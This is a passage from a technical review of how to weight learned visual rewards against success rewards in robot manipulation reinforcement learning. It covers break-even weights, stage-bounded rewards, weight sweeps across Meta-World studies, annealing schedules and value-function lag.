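The −1 in this formula is essential because the learned reward has a weight of 1. At a discount factor of 0.995, applied once per chunk, that weight is 180 times the break-even weight for hovering at a score of 0.9. With the −1, hovering at 0.9 forever returns −20, while finishing immediately returns the final score, which is close to +1. Even a false positive score of exactly 1 would only raise the return from hovering to 0.

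The protection weakens if the robot has to retreat before it can succeed. Suppose the arm hovers at a score of 0.9 with a bad grip and must let go and try again, scoring 0.1 per chunk, before finishing with a score of 1. The retreat is worthwhile only if it takes at most 24 chunks. If the bad grip scores 0.99, the limit falls to 3 chunks. Under DSRL's reward of −1 per chunk, with no learned score, any route to success, however long, would beat hovering.

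The offset also creates termination bias, the incentive to end an episode early by failing. *Return-based Scaling* notes that the offset also makes the value network estimate how much time is left in the episode, which can dominate what the network has to learn. A budgeted positive score avoids both problems but leaves the incentive to delay.

### TimeRewarder and the coefficient on success

In *TimeRewarder*, Liu and colleagues give success a much smaller share of the total reward, and their robots still learn. The visual reward is the predicted temporal distance between adjacent frames, which is about 0.01 per step and about 1 in total for a 100-frame expert video.

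*TimeRewarder* learns to measure small steps by sampling pairs of frames with a probability inversely proportional to the distance between them, so it sees many near neighbours and some distant pairs. It also trains on pairs in reverse order, which stand in for failures. Without them, performance dropped sharply on stick-push and basketball because the model counted failed grasps as partial progress. In one failed attempt at opening a window, the gripper made the opening motion without touching the handle. Two competing models rewarded this motion, but *TimeRewarder* did not.

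Liu and colleagues set α, their coefficient on the success reward, to ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 trajectories. If the largest were 0.03, α would be 0.3, which corresponds to a weight ρ of about 3.3. A complete attempt would then earn about 1 from progress and 0.3 from a single success reward. The learned reward would be more than three times the reward for one success, whereas *DenseReward* never lets it exceed that amount.

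Liu and colleagues adopted the rule because it makes reward models with different output ranges comparable. But a single outlier in those 100 trajectories would set the coefficient for the whole run, and a reward that is always negative would give success a negative coefficient. Using a high percentile of the absolute values would fix both problems.

The main experiment covers ten Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer or window, pulling a lever and dropping a ball into a basket, with 100 expert videos and 200,000 environment interactions per task and eight random seeds. *TimeRewarder* reached nearly perfect success on nine of the ten. It also learned faster and finished higher than the competing learned rewards on nine, and beat Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on nine. All the learned rewards were combined with the success reward, but no baseline was trained on the success reward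 alone. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much *TimeRewarder* adds to the success reward, only how it performs against other learned rewards.

#### Why the coefficient seemed not to matter

Liu and colleagues state that performance is not sensitive to α. They compared α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 with the adaptive rule, again with eight seeds. In the form used here, these values correspond to weights of 10, 2 and 1 on the learned reward. A tenfold range is a fair test, but they tried it on only three tasks: pressing a button, opening a door and opening a drawer. They left out stick-push and basketball, where changes to the method had made the most difference.

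When Liu and colleagues removed the success reward (α = 0), no run succeeded on any of the ten tasks within 200,000 frames, although the robots learned to complete parts of them. Some value of α between 0 and 0.1 must therefore be too small, at least for this training length.

The range may be flat because *TimeRewarder* rewards the change in progress. An arm that stops at 90% gets no more reward for waiting, while finishing adds the last 0.1 of progress plus α, so finishing gives more reward at every positive α.

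This holds only as long as the model's errors are small. Suppose the model gives a motionless arm b of progress per step. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever is worth 100b, and finishing from 90% is worth 0.1 + α. Waiting is worth more if b exceeds 0.002 at α = 0.1, or 0.011 at α = 1. Real progress in a 100-frame video is about 0.01 per step, so at α = 0.1, the lowest value tested, an error of a fifth of normal progress would be enough to favor waiting. At α = 1, the highest, the model would have to mistake standing still for normal progress. A larger α therefore makes the combined reward more tolerant of the model's errors, but tests on three tasks where the model was accurate would not show this benefit.

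Two other explanations are possible. The tasks may have been easy enough for any coefficient in the range to work. Success may also have contributed more to the total reward than α suggests, since the success indicator depends on the current image and would reward the robot repeatedly if episodes continued after success. Repeating the same sweep with the same model, once rewarding the change in progress and once rewarding the accumulated progress at every step, would separate these explanations, but Liu and colleagues did not run this experiment.

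### Bounds for each stage

Capping the visual reward over a whole episode does not constrain how the visual model ranks the states within it. If the task has recognisable stages, such as grasping an object and then placing it, the designer can also ensure that no state in one stage scores higher than a state in the next.

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, do this with the reward

R = k + α · tanh(D_k)

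where k is the number of the current stage and D_k is the output of a discriminator for that stage. The discriminator learns to tell attempts that got past stage k from attempts that did not. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the top of stage k is k + α and the bottom of the next is k + 1 − α. The stages cannot overlap if α is below 1/2. Mu and colleagues use 1/3, so stage 0 runs from −1/3 to 1/3 and stage 1 from 2/3 to 4/3.

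Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects and used them to train new robots on others, for example from 74 household objects to about 1,600 unfamiliar shapes. The learned rewards worked better than the stage number alone on all three task families (pick-and-place, faucets and cabinet doors) and came close to hand-written rewards on the first two. When they replaced the formula with a sum of the discriminator outputs for all stages, performance dropped significantly. That supports the stage structure, but the evidence for visual rewards is indirect because the stage numbers came from checks on the simulator's internal state, such as contact forces on the fingers, and most of the discriminators also used that state instead of images. A version with 3D point clouds performed similarly on pick-and-place.

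*Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recognises the stages from images. A VLM divides 30 expert demonstrations per task into K stages, and a smaller network learns to identify the current stage from recent frames. A second network estimates progress p within that stage, from 0 to 1. The reward is k/K + p/K until the task succeeds, and 1 on success. With four stages, the reward in the second stage (k = 1) stays between 0.25 and 0.5 per step, however wrong the progress estimate is.

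In the ManiSkill simulator, PPO with this reward succeeded in 96% of trials at pulling a cube, 94% at pushing one and 63% at picking one up. With the success reward alone, the rates were 0%, 0% and 1%. A hand-written reward matched the first two figures and reached 96% at picking up the cube. All these results are from the best checkpoints, so they are somewhat optimistic.

Stage bounds put states in the right order, but the return also depends on how long the robot stays in each state. In Yang and colleagues' formula, an unfinished state in the last stage can score almost 1, and success scores 1. If success ends the episode, staying at 0.9 for two steps gives a higher return than finishing. *DrS* has the same weakness. In a three-stage task at its discount factor of 0.8, staying at the top of the last stage without finishing gives a return of 11.7, while success gives 3 if the robot receives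 the reward once and 15 if it receives it at every step from then on. Stage bounds therefore suit environments that keep giving the success reward for as long as the task stays complete. In other environments, they also need an episode budget or a reward for the change in score.

The bound also doesn't limit the error from a wrong stage label. Yang and colleagues allow the stage to advance beyond grasping only when a separate network detects a stable grasp. When they removed this check on two tasks, the reward advanced to the next stage before the gripper held the object, and the robot often moved an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. Using more stages limits the damage from a bad progress estimate to 1/K per step, but adds boundaries where the stage classifier can make this mistake.

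## Choosing a fixed weight from the evidence of sweeps

A break-even calculation or an episode budget puts an upper limit on the weight. To find which weight below that limit makes a robot learn best, researchers need a sweep, in which they train the same robot at several weights and compare success rates. The sweeps available for robot manipulation are small, and most studies that add a visual reward to a success reward use a single weight throughout. Fu and colleagues compared several ways of using a visual reward at one weight, and then varied the weight on two tasks.

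### One weight on ten tasks

Fu and colleagues trained SAC on ten Meta-World tasks for one million steps per run, with five random seeds and a weight of 0.05. The policy observed the positions of the arm and the objects, so camera images affected only the reward. The main visual reward was the cosine similarity from LIV, a vision-language model trained to produce rewards for robots. The table shows average success at the end of training and lists two of the ten tasks separately.

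| Reward and method | Ten-task average | Open a door | Open a window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 37.0% | 50% | 80% |
| Visual reward alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Success + raw LIV | 28.0% | 0% | 40% |
| Success + raw CLIP | 38.0% | 60% | 80% |
| Success + LIV, with relay exploration | 54.0% | 80% | 80% |
| Success + LIV, with relay exploration and alignment | 76.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Success + CLIP, with relay exploration and alignment | 70.0% | 100% | 80% |

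The goal stayed in one place and the evaluation was deterministic, so each run scored either 0% or 100%, and each average summarises 50 such results. Five such runs cannot average 50%, so the 50% entry for opening a door is doubtful. Adding raw LIV lowered the number of successful runs from 18 or 19 to 14, a drop that could easily be due to chance, and adding raw CLIP did not lower it. The claim that an uncorrected visual reward hurts therefore rests mainly on results from particular tasks, above all opening the door.

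In the window-closing task, the failed policies moved the gripper close to the window but never touched the handle. In the door-opening task, they moved it to where it would have been after opening the door and kept it there, also without touching the handle. The paper's text describes these policies as trained on the visual reward alone, but the figure's caption lists both rewards. Either way, none of the five runs that combined the success reward with raw LIV opened the door.

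The weight of 0.05 was below the break-even point, because finishing still returned more than hovering forever. Fu and colleagues subtract 1 from the success reward at every step, and a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the reward for each unfinished step is at most −0.95. Hovering forever therefore returns −95 or less. Finishing returns between −5 and 5 from the moment of success, whether success ends the episode or the success reward continues. The arm at the door was stuck because it had never succeeded, so a lower weight would have helped little.

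Relay exploration addresses this problem by alternating control between an agent trained on both rewards and one trained only on the success reward. Control switches every 50, 100, 150 or 200 steps within an episode. Both agents store their steps in one replay buffer, so the first can learn from a success that the second reaches by chance. The alternation stops once the buffer holds 2,500 samples from successful attempts. With relay exploration, the average rose from 28% to 54% at the same weight.

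Alignment corrects the visual reward itself. Fu and colleagues freeze the vision-language model and train two small networks that adjust its image and text vectors. The loss trains these networks to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones by a margin of 0.1, and later frames of a successful attempt above earlier ones. Before the first success, the loss ranks frames from failed attempts by their similarity to a picture of the goal. Without that picture, the average was 70% instead of 76%.

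Every method scored 0% on two tasks, inserting a peg and picking and placing a puck. When the goal position changed between episodes, the full method's advantage over the success reward alone shrank from 39 points to 15 (64.6% against 49.8%).

#### The sweep on two tasks

Fu and colleagues then varied the weight on two tasks with changing goal positions: opening a drawer and pressing a button from above. Large weights usually performed poorly, which they attribute to the inaccurate visual reward distracting the agent from the success reward. Small weights sometimes slowed learning or made the results vary more.

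Two tasks are enough to show that both problems occur, but not to locate the best weight. At a weight of 0.05, the success rates on these tasks had standard deviations of 27 and 33 points across seeds. If other weights vary as much, two averages of five runs each must differ by more than 40 points to be distinguishable from chance. The choice of tasks also matters. The success reward alone reached only 40% on the drawer and 16% on the button, which left plenty of room for a visual reward to help. It reached 100% on closing a drawer, so no weight could have raised the success rate on that task.

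### A wider sweep with a different answer

In the master's thesis *Shaping Rewards with Temporal Information to Guide Reinforcement Learning*, Lundgren (2025) repeated the sweep on six Meta-World tasks with the same aligned reward and found that much larger weights worked better. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes in a 150-episode window, averaged over four seeds. The window ended after 200 to 1,000 training episodes, depending on the task.

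| Task | ρ = 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 53.5 | 41.7 | 60.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 | 53.5 |
| Open a door | 35.2 | 41.5 | 60.2 | 83.0 | 85.0 | 87.7 |
| Open a window | 39.7 | 47.7 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 54.3 | 49.2 |
| Close a window | 32.8 | 24.5 | 49.0 | 42.7 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| Push a puck | 28.0 | 35.0 | 43.7 | 56.5 | 48.8 | 40.3 |
| Press a button | 56.2 | 76.8 | 83.3 | 89.3 | 86.3 | 88.8 |
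| Average | 40.9 | 44.5 | 58.6 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 62.0 |

Of the five non-zero weights, 0.05 scored lowest on all six tasks. If the weight made no difference, the chance of one particular weight coming last six times would be about 1 in 16,000. The four larger weights are much harder to separate, because their averages lie within about 5 points of each other and their ranking changes from task to task. A weight of 1 on every task gives an average of 63.8. Picking the best weight for each task would raise that only to 66.9, and some of the gain would come from selecting lucky runs.

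Lundgren started every run with 50 successful trajectories in the replay buffer. This removes the stage in which a robot gets stuck before its first success, and it gives the alignment loss good data from the beginning. Lundgren suggests that this made the visual reward more accurate, so the robot could handle a larger weight. Lundgren also notes that the goals were fixed, whereas Fu and colleagues varied them in their sweep. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

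The scores measure learning speed. Almost every method reached nearly 100% within 1,000 episodes, so Lundgren measured earlier, and the table can't show which weight gives the best final policy. Similarly, in *WoVR* (2026), a dense visual reward sped up early training but ended at about the same level as a binary reward.

A weight of 4 is far above the break-even weight of 0.033, but the two apply under different conditions. In Lundgren's plot of a successful attempt, the episode continues after success, and the aligned score rises throughout. If the finished state keeps the highest score, there is no break-even weight to exceed. The same weight would be riskier with raw LIV. Fu and colleagues found that raw LIV sometimes scored the states of a half-trained policy, which never completed the task, at least as high as an expert's finished state.

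### Leaving out one of the two rewards

Other studies keep the weight fixed and drop one term. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Reward*, train a video diffusion model on recordings of experts. When recent frames look like an expert's, the model's predictions of the next frame vary less, and the robot earns more. On nine of their ten tasks, the sum is

r = r_success + 0.05 · r_video + 0.95 · r_novelty

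where the last term is a bonus for unfamiliar images. One baseline keeps the success reward and the novelty bonus but omits the video reward, which makes it a fairer comparison than the success reward alone. That baseline made progress on moderately hard Meta-World tasks but did poorly with a simulated dexterous hand. The full sum beat the strongest baseline by 38% on seven Meta-World tasks and by 35% on three tasks with the hand, over five seeds.

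When Huang and colleagues removed the success reward instead, performance dropped sharply on two hand tasks, with three seeds. The drop was smaller for opening a door, probably because the novelty bonus also rewards the sight of an open door. They also found that setting the coefficient on the success reward too low hurt performance. This result does not isolate the effect of the visual weight, because lowering that coefficient raises the relative weight of both the video reward and the novelty bonus, and the novelty bonus has the larger coefficient.

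Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, come closer to isolating it. They train a model to score how well the video so far matches the instruction, with later frames of a successful attempt scoring higher. The total reward is 50 · r_success + r_learned, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.02 on the learned reward. They chose this after trying the equivalent of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01, which "also performed quite well". This suggests that the usable range spans at least a factor of twenty, but they tried nothing above 0.02, so its upper end is unknown.

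Their weight of 0.02 is also much further from Fu and colleagues' 0.05 than it looks, because Alakuijala and colleagues rescale the visual reward so that its discounted sum has a standard deviation of about 1. At a weight of 0.02, a typical difference in that sum is worth a fiftieth of one success reward. With an unscaled cosine and γ = 0.99, holding a similarity of 0.3 forever at a weight of 0.05 is worth 1.5 success rewards. A weight copied from a paper will therefore have a different effect if the visual reward is scaled differently.

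On 25 Meta-World tasks with five seeds, adding the visual reward raised success from 58% to 78% when the model had seen videos of all the tasks, but by only 5 points when it had learned solely from other robots' recordings. Alakuijala and colleagues measured success at the point in training where Meta-World's hand-written reward solves each task, so these figures also reflect how quickly the robot learned. They kept the multiplier of 50 in the success-only runs because it seemed to work better than 1 or 10 on some tasks. Otherwise, a change in overall reward scale could be mistaken for a benefit of the visual reward.

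*TeViR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses far more visual reward. A video model generates eight frames of the task from the first camera image and the instruction. At each step, the robot earns the similarity between its camera image and the best-matching generated frame it has reached, plus 0.125 times that frame's position in the sequence. The visual part can reach about 1.75 per step, compared with 1 for success. On eight Meta-World tasks with three seeds, the robot learned faster with the full sum than with the success reward alone, with which it managed to close a door but struggled to open one. The full sum also included a novelty bonus, so the faster learning can't be attributed to the visual reward alone.

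When Chen and colleagues replaced the true success signal with the video model's estimate of success, training became less stable, and some tasks no longer reached 100% even with twice as many steps. Other visual rewards fared worse without the success reward. With the reward from Huang and colleagues, the robot learned to close a door, but then the policy collapsed. RoboCLIP, which compares a whole attempt with the instruction and gives a single reward at the end, failed on almost every task.

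*ReWiND* (2025) uses a progress score plus a fixed bonus for success as its reward. The training data for the score include demonstrations played forwards and then partly backwards, which makes a grasp look like a drop. On eight unfamiliar Meta-World tasks with three seeds, policies trained with this reward reached a 79% success rate after 100,000 steps, while those trained with the success reward alone stayed near zero. The success-only policies had also been pretrained on the success reward alone, so the gap includes the benefit of a better starting policy. Training was also only a tenth as long as in Fu and colleagues' work, which left little time for a rare success to occur.

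*Self-Correcting VLA* (2026), a newer example, removes a guidance reward based on predicted physical changes and concludes that the reward is essential for getting started on complex tasks. The table gives all sums relative to a success reward of 1.

| Study | Visual reward and its weight | Tasks and seeds | Effect of varying or removing a term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Cosine similarity, 0.05 | 10 tasks, 5 seeds; sweep on 2 tasks | Large weights usually poor, small ones sometimes slow or variable |
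| Lundgren | Aligned cosine similarity, 0.05 to 4 | 6 tasks, 4 seeds | 0.05 slowest; similar averages from 0.25 to 4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Standardised video reward, 0.05, plus novelty bonus | 10 tasks, 5 seeds; removal on 2 tasks, 3 seeds | Sharp drop without the success reward |
| Alakuijala and colleagues | Rescaled video-text score, 0.02 | 25 tasks, 5 seeds | 58% without the visual reward, 78% with it |
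| Chen and colleagues | Similarity plus progress, 1, plus novelty bonus | 8 tasks, 3 seeds | Slower without the learned terms, less stable without the success reward |
| *ReWiND* | Progress score with a fixed success bonus | 8 tasks, 3 seeds | Near zero without the visual reward, 79% with it |

### How far the best middle value holds

Researchers often say that a middle weight works best. In one sense this is almost bound to be true, because if a robot fails on the success reward alone and on the visual reward alone, any weight that works must lie between zero and infinity. It is more useful to know how wide the working range is and whether it changes with the task or the reward model.

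Lundgren's results fit a broad plateau better than a peak. Pushing the puck had the clearest peak, with a score of 56.5 at a weight of 1 and lower scores at smaller and larger weights. Opening the door improved up to the largest weight tested. Opening the drawer gained little from any weight, and its scores at 0 and 4 were identical. Liu and colleagues reported that *TimeRewarder* was insensitive to weights from 1 to 10, which also looks like a plateau, though on only three tasks.

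The plateau also covers different weights for different reward models. It includes 0.001 to 0.02 for the rescaled scores of Alakuijala and colleagues and 0.25 to 4 for Lundgren's aligned cosine. Differences in scaling explain part of this gap, and the 50 successes in Lundgren's replay buffer may also contribute. A default weight therefore makes sense only for a particular reward model, scaling and starting point. For a new combination, the search should cover several powers of ten, and fine-tuning within the plateau is unlikely to be worth the effort.

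### Whether a better reward model allows a larger weight

The break-even formula suggests that a better model should raise the break-even weight if the episode continues after success, because it brings the highest score of any unfinished state down towards the score of the finished state.

Experiments support a related but weaker claim, that a better model gives better results at the same weight. Alakuijala and colleagues compared six reward models on six unfamiliar tasks, using the same rescaling and a weight of 0.02 for all of them. Their own model reached 72%, LOReL 59% and RoboCLIP 50%, compared with 41% for the success reward alone. LIV may be above or below that baseline, because the paper gives its average as 39% but its separate figures for easy and hard tasks imply 52%. Voltron reached only 29% and R3M 16%, so a poor model can evidently hurt performance even at a small weight.

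The instruction can also affect performance. When Fu and colleagues replaced the instructions for the drawer and button tasks with the word "None" and left the rest of their method unchanged, performance usually suffered. A more detailed instruction, such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer", could speed up learning. Rewriting an instruction takes much less effort than running a sweep, so it should come first.

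Lundgren's second set of runs varies both quality and weight. The thesis adds a reward for the change between recent images. One version of this reward uses only the change, and the other also uses the current image. The ordinary image reward stays in the sum at a weight of 0.05, which is too small to have much effect.

| Visual reward | Weight 1.5 | Weight 4 | Weight 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change between images only | 61.2 | 59.1 | 55.7 |
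| Change plus current image | 77.4 | 78.2 | 73.8 |

The better reward outperforms the worse one at every weight. Between the smallest and largest weights, performance drops by 3.6 points with the better reward and 5.5 points with the worse one. With four seeds per task, that difference is too small to show that the better reward has a wider range of usable weights.

To test properly whether the plateau narrows as the reward model gets worse, researchers would need to degrade one model step by step and repeat the whole weight sweep at each level. Chen and colleagues have already shown how to degrade a model. They added noise to the generated videos and trained without the true success reward. Success at pressing a handle from the side held at 96.7% with moderate noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels), then fell to 76.7% at 15 decibels and 6.7% at 10. The full test would add the success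 reward and vary the visual reward's weight at each noise level.

### Running a sweep

The weights in the grid should be spaced by equal ratios, because doubling a weight of 0.01 matters about as much as doubling a weight of 1. Steps of 0.2 from 0 to 1 would test nothing between 0 and 0.2. For a 500-step episode with a budget weight of 0.002, a first grid could be 0, 0.0002, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.2. If the break-even weight is 0.033, the robot should hover when the weight is 0.2. If it finishes reliably at that weight, the break-even calculation probably used the wrong ending rule or too high a hovering score, and larger weights are worth trying.

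Every sweep should include a run with the visual reward's weight set to zero and the same success reward, replay buffer, demonstrations and exploration bonus as the other runs. Otherwise, the effect of something else can be mistaken for the effect of the visual reward, as the novelty bonus in Chen and colleagues' comparison shows.

Three to five seeds on one task are rarely enough to compare weights. If the standard deviation between runs is 30 points, detecting a 20-point difference four times out of five takes about 35 runs per weight. Using six seeds on each of six tasks provides about that many runs and also shows whether the result depends on the task. Testing five weights this way takes 180 runs. On one graphics card, that is 540 hours at the three hours per run that Fu and colleagues report for their state-based experiments, or about 3,400 hours at the 19 hours per run of Alakuijala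 and colleagues.

A sweep needs fewer runs if it starts with two seeds per task, discards the weights that clearly fail, and then runs new seeds for only zero and the best two weights. The final comparison should use only the new seeds, because luck partly determines which weights look best in the first round. Even this is a lot of runs for a physical robot, so most of the search has to happen in simulation, and the results may not carry over. In *ReWiND*, the visual reward from Alakuijala and colleagues reached about 40% in simulation, but an hour of training on real arms raised success only from 8% to 10%.

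Weights should be compared by success rate alone, measured in evaluation episodes at a training length fixed in advance. Total reward is useless for this because a larger weight raises it even if the robot behaves exactly as before, and a hovering robot can raise it further. The number of episodes before the first success is worth recording separately as a diagnostic. In Lundgren's door-opening runs at a weight of 0.05 without preloaded successes, that number averaged 420 with a standard deviation of 335, a spread wide enough to hide any effect of the weight on later learning.

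If several weights perform equally well, the smallest is the safest choice because it leaves the most room below break-even. If the best weight is at the end of the grid, the grid needs extending. If a weight of zero performs best, the visual reward is either unnecessary or misleading, and trying a different model or prompt is a better next step than using a finer grid. If every weight gives a 0% success rate, as on the peg and pick-and-place tasks, the robot first needs some experience of success.

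## Reducing the weight on a fixed timetable

A fixed weight has to suit two stages of training that call for different weights. Before the robot succeeds regularly, the learned reward is almost the only feedback it gets. Once the policy is good, the success reward gives enough feedback, and a capable policy is also better at finding states that the visual model scores too highly. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a VLM's yes-or-no judgements collected more and more predicted reward on a nut-assembly task but never assembled the nut. In *WoVR*, a dense visual reward sped up early training without improving the final result, which suggests that removing the reward later need not hurt performance much. Annealing the weight is meant to keep the early benefit and remove the reward before the policy learns to exploit it.

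### Three schedules

Let n be the number of training steps so far, ρ₀ the starting weight and n_s the step at which the reduction begins. A hard switch drops the weight to zero at once:

ρ(n) = ρ₀ before n_s, and 0 afterwards

Linear decay lowers it by equal amounts until a chosen end, n_e:

ρ(n) = ρ₀ · (1 − (n − n_s)/(n_e − n_s)) between n_s and n_e, and 0 afterwards

Exponential decay halves it every H steps:

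ρ(n) = ρ₀ · 2^(−(n − n_s)/H) after n_s

The table shows the three schedules with a starting weight of 0.05. The hard switch comes at step 400,000, the linear decay runs from step 200,000 to step 600,000, and the exponential decay starts at step 200,000 with a half-life of 100,000 steps.

| Training step | Hard switch | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 300,000 | 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.025 |
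| 400,000 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 600,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0031 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 |

A hard switch is the simplest choice and needs the least compute, because the visual model can be turned off at n_s. In *WoVR*, collecting experience with a 2-billion-parameter VLM as the reward model took about three times as long as with a small success classifier. At that ratio, turning the VLM off after 40% of training would cut collection time by 40%. The drawback is that the learner must adapt to the whole change at once.

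Linear decay lowers the visual reward's weight at a constant rate until only the success reward remains. Exponential decay makes its largest cuts first, so it falls below the break-even weight soonest. With a break-even weight of 0.033, that happens at about step 258,000, compared with 333,000 for linear decay. Under exponential decay, the visual reward then keeps a small weight for a long time, which is useful if it still helps at a tenth of its original weight. The weight never reaches zero, so the schedule needs a cut-off if training is to end on the success reward alone.

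### The annealed progress reward in AtomicRL

In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use linear decay when fine-tuning VLA policies on LIBERO-LONG, a set of ten long manipulation tasks. Their reward model, a progress critic, uses recent observations and actions to estimate how much of the current subtask the robot has done and whether the subtask is complete. They trained it on 150 annotated trajectories, including failures, and kept it fixed during reinforcement learning.

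Zhang and colleagues convert the critic's output into a potential Φ, roughly the fraction of the whole task completed, and the learned reward is γΦ(next state) − Φ(state). This is potential-based shaping, except that they set the learned reward to zero on the last step instead of subtracting the remaining potential. A robot that runs out of time at a potential of 0.8 therefore keeps that 0.8, discounted and multiplied by the weight. As in *Tev*, this can favour reliable near-misses over occasional successes, so there is still a bias for annealing to correct.

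The schedule is the linear formula above, except that a fraction of the starting weight remains after the decay. If that fraction is zero, the decay removes the learned reward completely. Zhang and colleagues give no values for the fraction, the starting weight, or the start and end of the decay, so others cannot reproduce the schedule.

They tested the reward by starting training from a deliberately weak checkpoint, trained on fewer demonstrations than the one in their main experiments. They used both PPO and their own optimiser, SAPO. SAPO changes how PPO assigns credit, so that failure in a later subtask counts less against actions in subtasks the robot had already completed. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-LONG.

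| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward alone | 78.2% | 87.8% |
| With a reward for each completed subtask | 80.2% | 89.4% |
| With the progress reward | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| With the progress reward, annealed | not reported | 89.6% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that under SAPO the subtask reward did better than the denser progress reward. They suggest that a dense reward speeds up early learning but may later dilute the success signal and steer the policy towards local gains, and they give this as their motivation for annealing. The evidence for the later harm is very weak. The gap under SAPO is 0.4 percentage points, which is two trials out of 500 (50 on each of ten tasks), and under PPO the progress reward is ahead by eight trials.

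The paper's text does not compare annealing with a constant weight, but its results allow the comparison. The 89.0% appears to come from the progress reward at a constant weight, and a separate breakdown of the method's components lists 89.6% for the annealed version. The gain is 0.6 points, or three trials. The 95% margin of error on that difference is about 4 points before counting variation between training runs, and reliably detecting a true difference of 0.6 points would take about 42,000 trials per method. The paper includes no annealed run under PPO, where the progress reward added 3.6 points instead of 1.2 and a schedule might have mattered more.

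*AtomicRL* therefore shows that an annealed reward can be part of a strong system, but not that annealing improves on a constant weight. The small difference is also expected, because a reward for changes in progress gives little incentive to hover even at a constant weight. A raw score given at every step would be a harder test.

### Earlier uses of a hard switch

*Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2020) tested Dense2Sparse, a method that makes a hard switch from a dense reward to a sparse one. A simulated arm had to touch or lift a 5 cm block. A neural network estimated the block's position from a single camera image, with an average error of about 1.4 cm, and the dense reward rose as the gripper approached the estimated position. The switch came after a preset number of episodes, which the paper does not give. All runs used TD3, an off-policy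 algorithm, with three seeds.

On the lifting task, the arm succeeded 60% of the time with the sparse reward throughout, 65% with the dense reward throughout, and 99% with the switch. The switch did as well as a run whose dense reward used the block's true position. The reaching task was initially too easy to distinguish the methods, with success rates of 95% for the sparse reward and 100% for the other two. Luo and colleagues then turned the camera without retraining the position network. The sparse reward's success rate fell to 50% at 5° and 33% at 10°, while the switched reward's stayed at about 100%. The policy took the same faulty position estimates as input, so it must have learned to correct for them.

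The dense reward's formula explains why removing it could help with lifting. A gripper 3 cm from the block's centre receives 0.71 per step without touching it, while one that has grasped the block receives only 1. After the switch, a gripper that isn't touching the block receives nothing. The dense reward also gives 2.25 for a lifted block, so the dense-only run resembles a weighted sum with a constant weight. This makes the rise from 65% to 99% better evidence for a timed switch than anything in *AtomicRL*. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of removing a learned reward from a success reward, because the "sparse" lifting reward gives 1 for touching the block and 1.25 for grasping it, so the arm continued to receive guidance after the switch.

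Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, removed the visual reward before the target task began. During pretraining, a simulated robot arm moved among random objects while R3M, a model trained on videos of people, scored how well the arm's behaviour matched an instruction such as picking up a cup. This score had a weight of 0.1, and a novelty bonus had a weight of 0.9. The arm then learned tasks from RLBench, another simulated suite, without the visual reward.

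Over three seeds, the pretrained arm consistently learned faster than one starting from scratch, and did as well as or better than one pretrained on the novelty bonus alone. It is unclear how much of this came from the meaning of the visual reward. On the cup task, pretraining on relevant instructions worked much better than pretraining on lines of Shakespeare when Adeniji and colleagues included the novelty bonus, but only about as well when they left it out. The final tasks also used a dense reward based on the simulator's true state, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pretrained arm could have kept learning from a success reward alone.

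Later work has mostly kept early guidance but changed what triggers its removal. *VLA-Stem* (2026) sets reward weights separately for each stage of a curriculum and rewards progress along a reference trajectory only in the early stages. *EaDex* (2026) reduces rewards for following human demonstrations once the robot hand's contact with the object is good enough. It sets a minimum wait before the first reduction and a pause between reductions. *UniBYD* (2025) bases a similar reduction on the success rate.

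### How the value function lags behind

The learning algorithm relies on its value function as well as the current reward, and it learned that function while the weight was higher. In the earlier example of an arm hovering at a score of 0.3, with a weight of 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the value of hovering is 1.5. After a hard switch, hovering is worth 0, but the value function's estimate is still 1.5, which is more than the 1 that the arm would get for finishing immediately. The arm will keep hovering until that estimate falls.

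The estimate falls slowly because the algorithm computes each new estimate from the old one. Each new target is the reward, now 0, plus 0.99 times the old estimate of the next state, which is the same hovering state. SAC and TD3 slow the fall more by taking the old estimate from a target network, a copy that typically moves 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. If the current network fits its targets perfectly, the estimate shrinks by 0.5% of 1%, or 0.005%, per update. It takes about 8,100 updates to fall from 1.5 to 1 and about 54,000 to fall from 1.5 to 0.1.

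A gradual decay gives the value function time to adjust. Under the same assumptions, the table shows the value that the function still assigns to hovering when a linearly decayed weight reaches zero.

| Length of the decay, in updates | Remaining value of hovering |
|---|---|
| 0 (hard switch) | 1.50 |
| 20,000 | 0.95 |
| 50,000 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.30 |
| 200,000 | 0.15 |

The time scale here is 1/(0.005 × (1 − γ)) updates, which is 20,000 at γ = 0.99. A decay should last several times that long. At γ = 0.999 the time scale is 200,000 updates and the hovering value starts at 15, so a schedule that worked at one discount factor may be far too fast at another.

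PPO adjusts sooner because it fits its value function to fresh episodes. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a common setting for how much PPO relies on observed rewards, each round of training keeps about 83% of the outdated value. The estimated value of hovering falls below 1 after three rounds and below 0.1 after fifteen.

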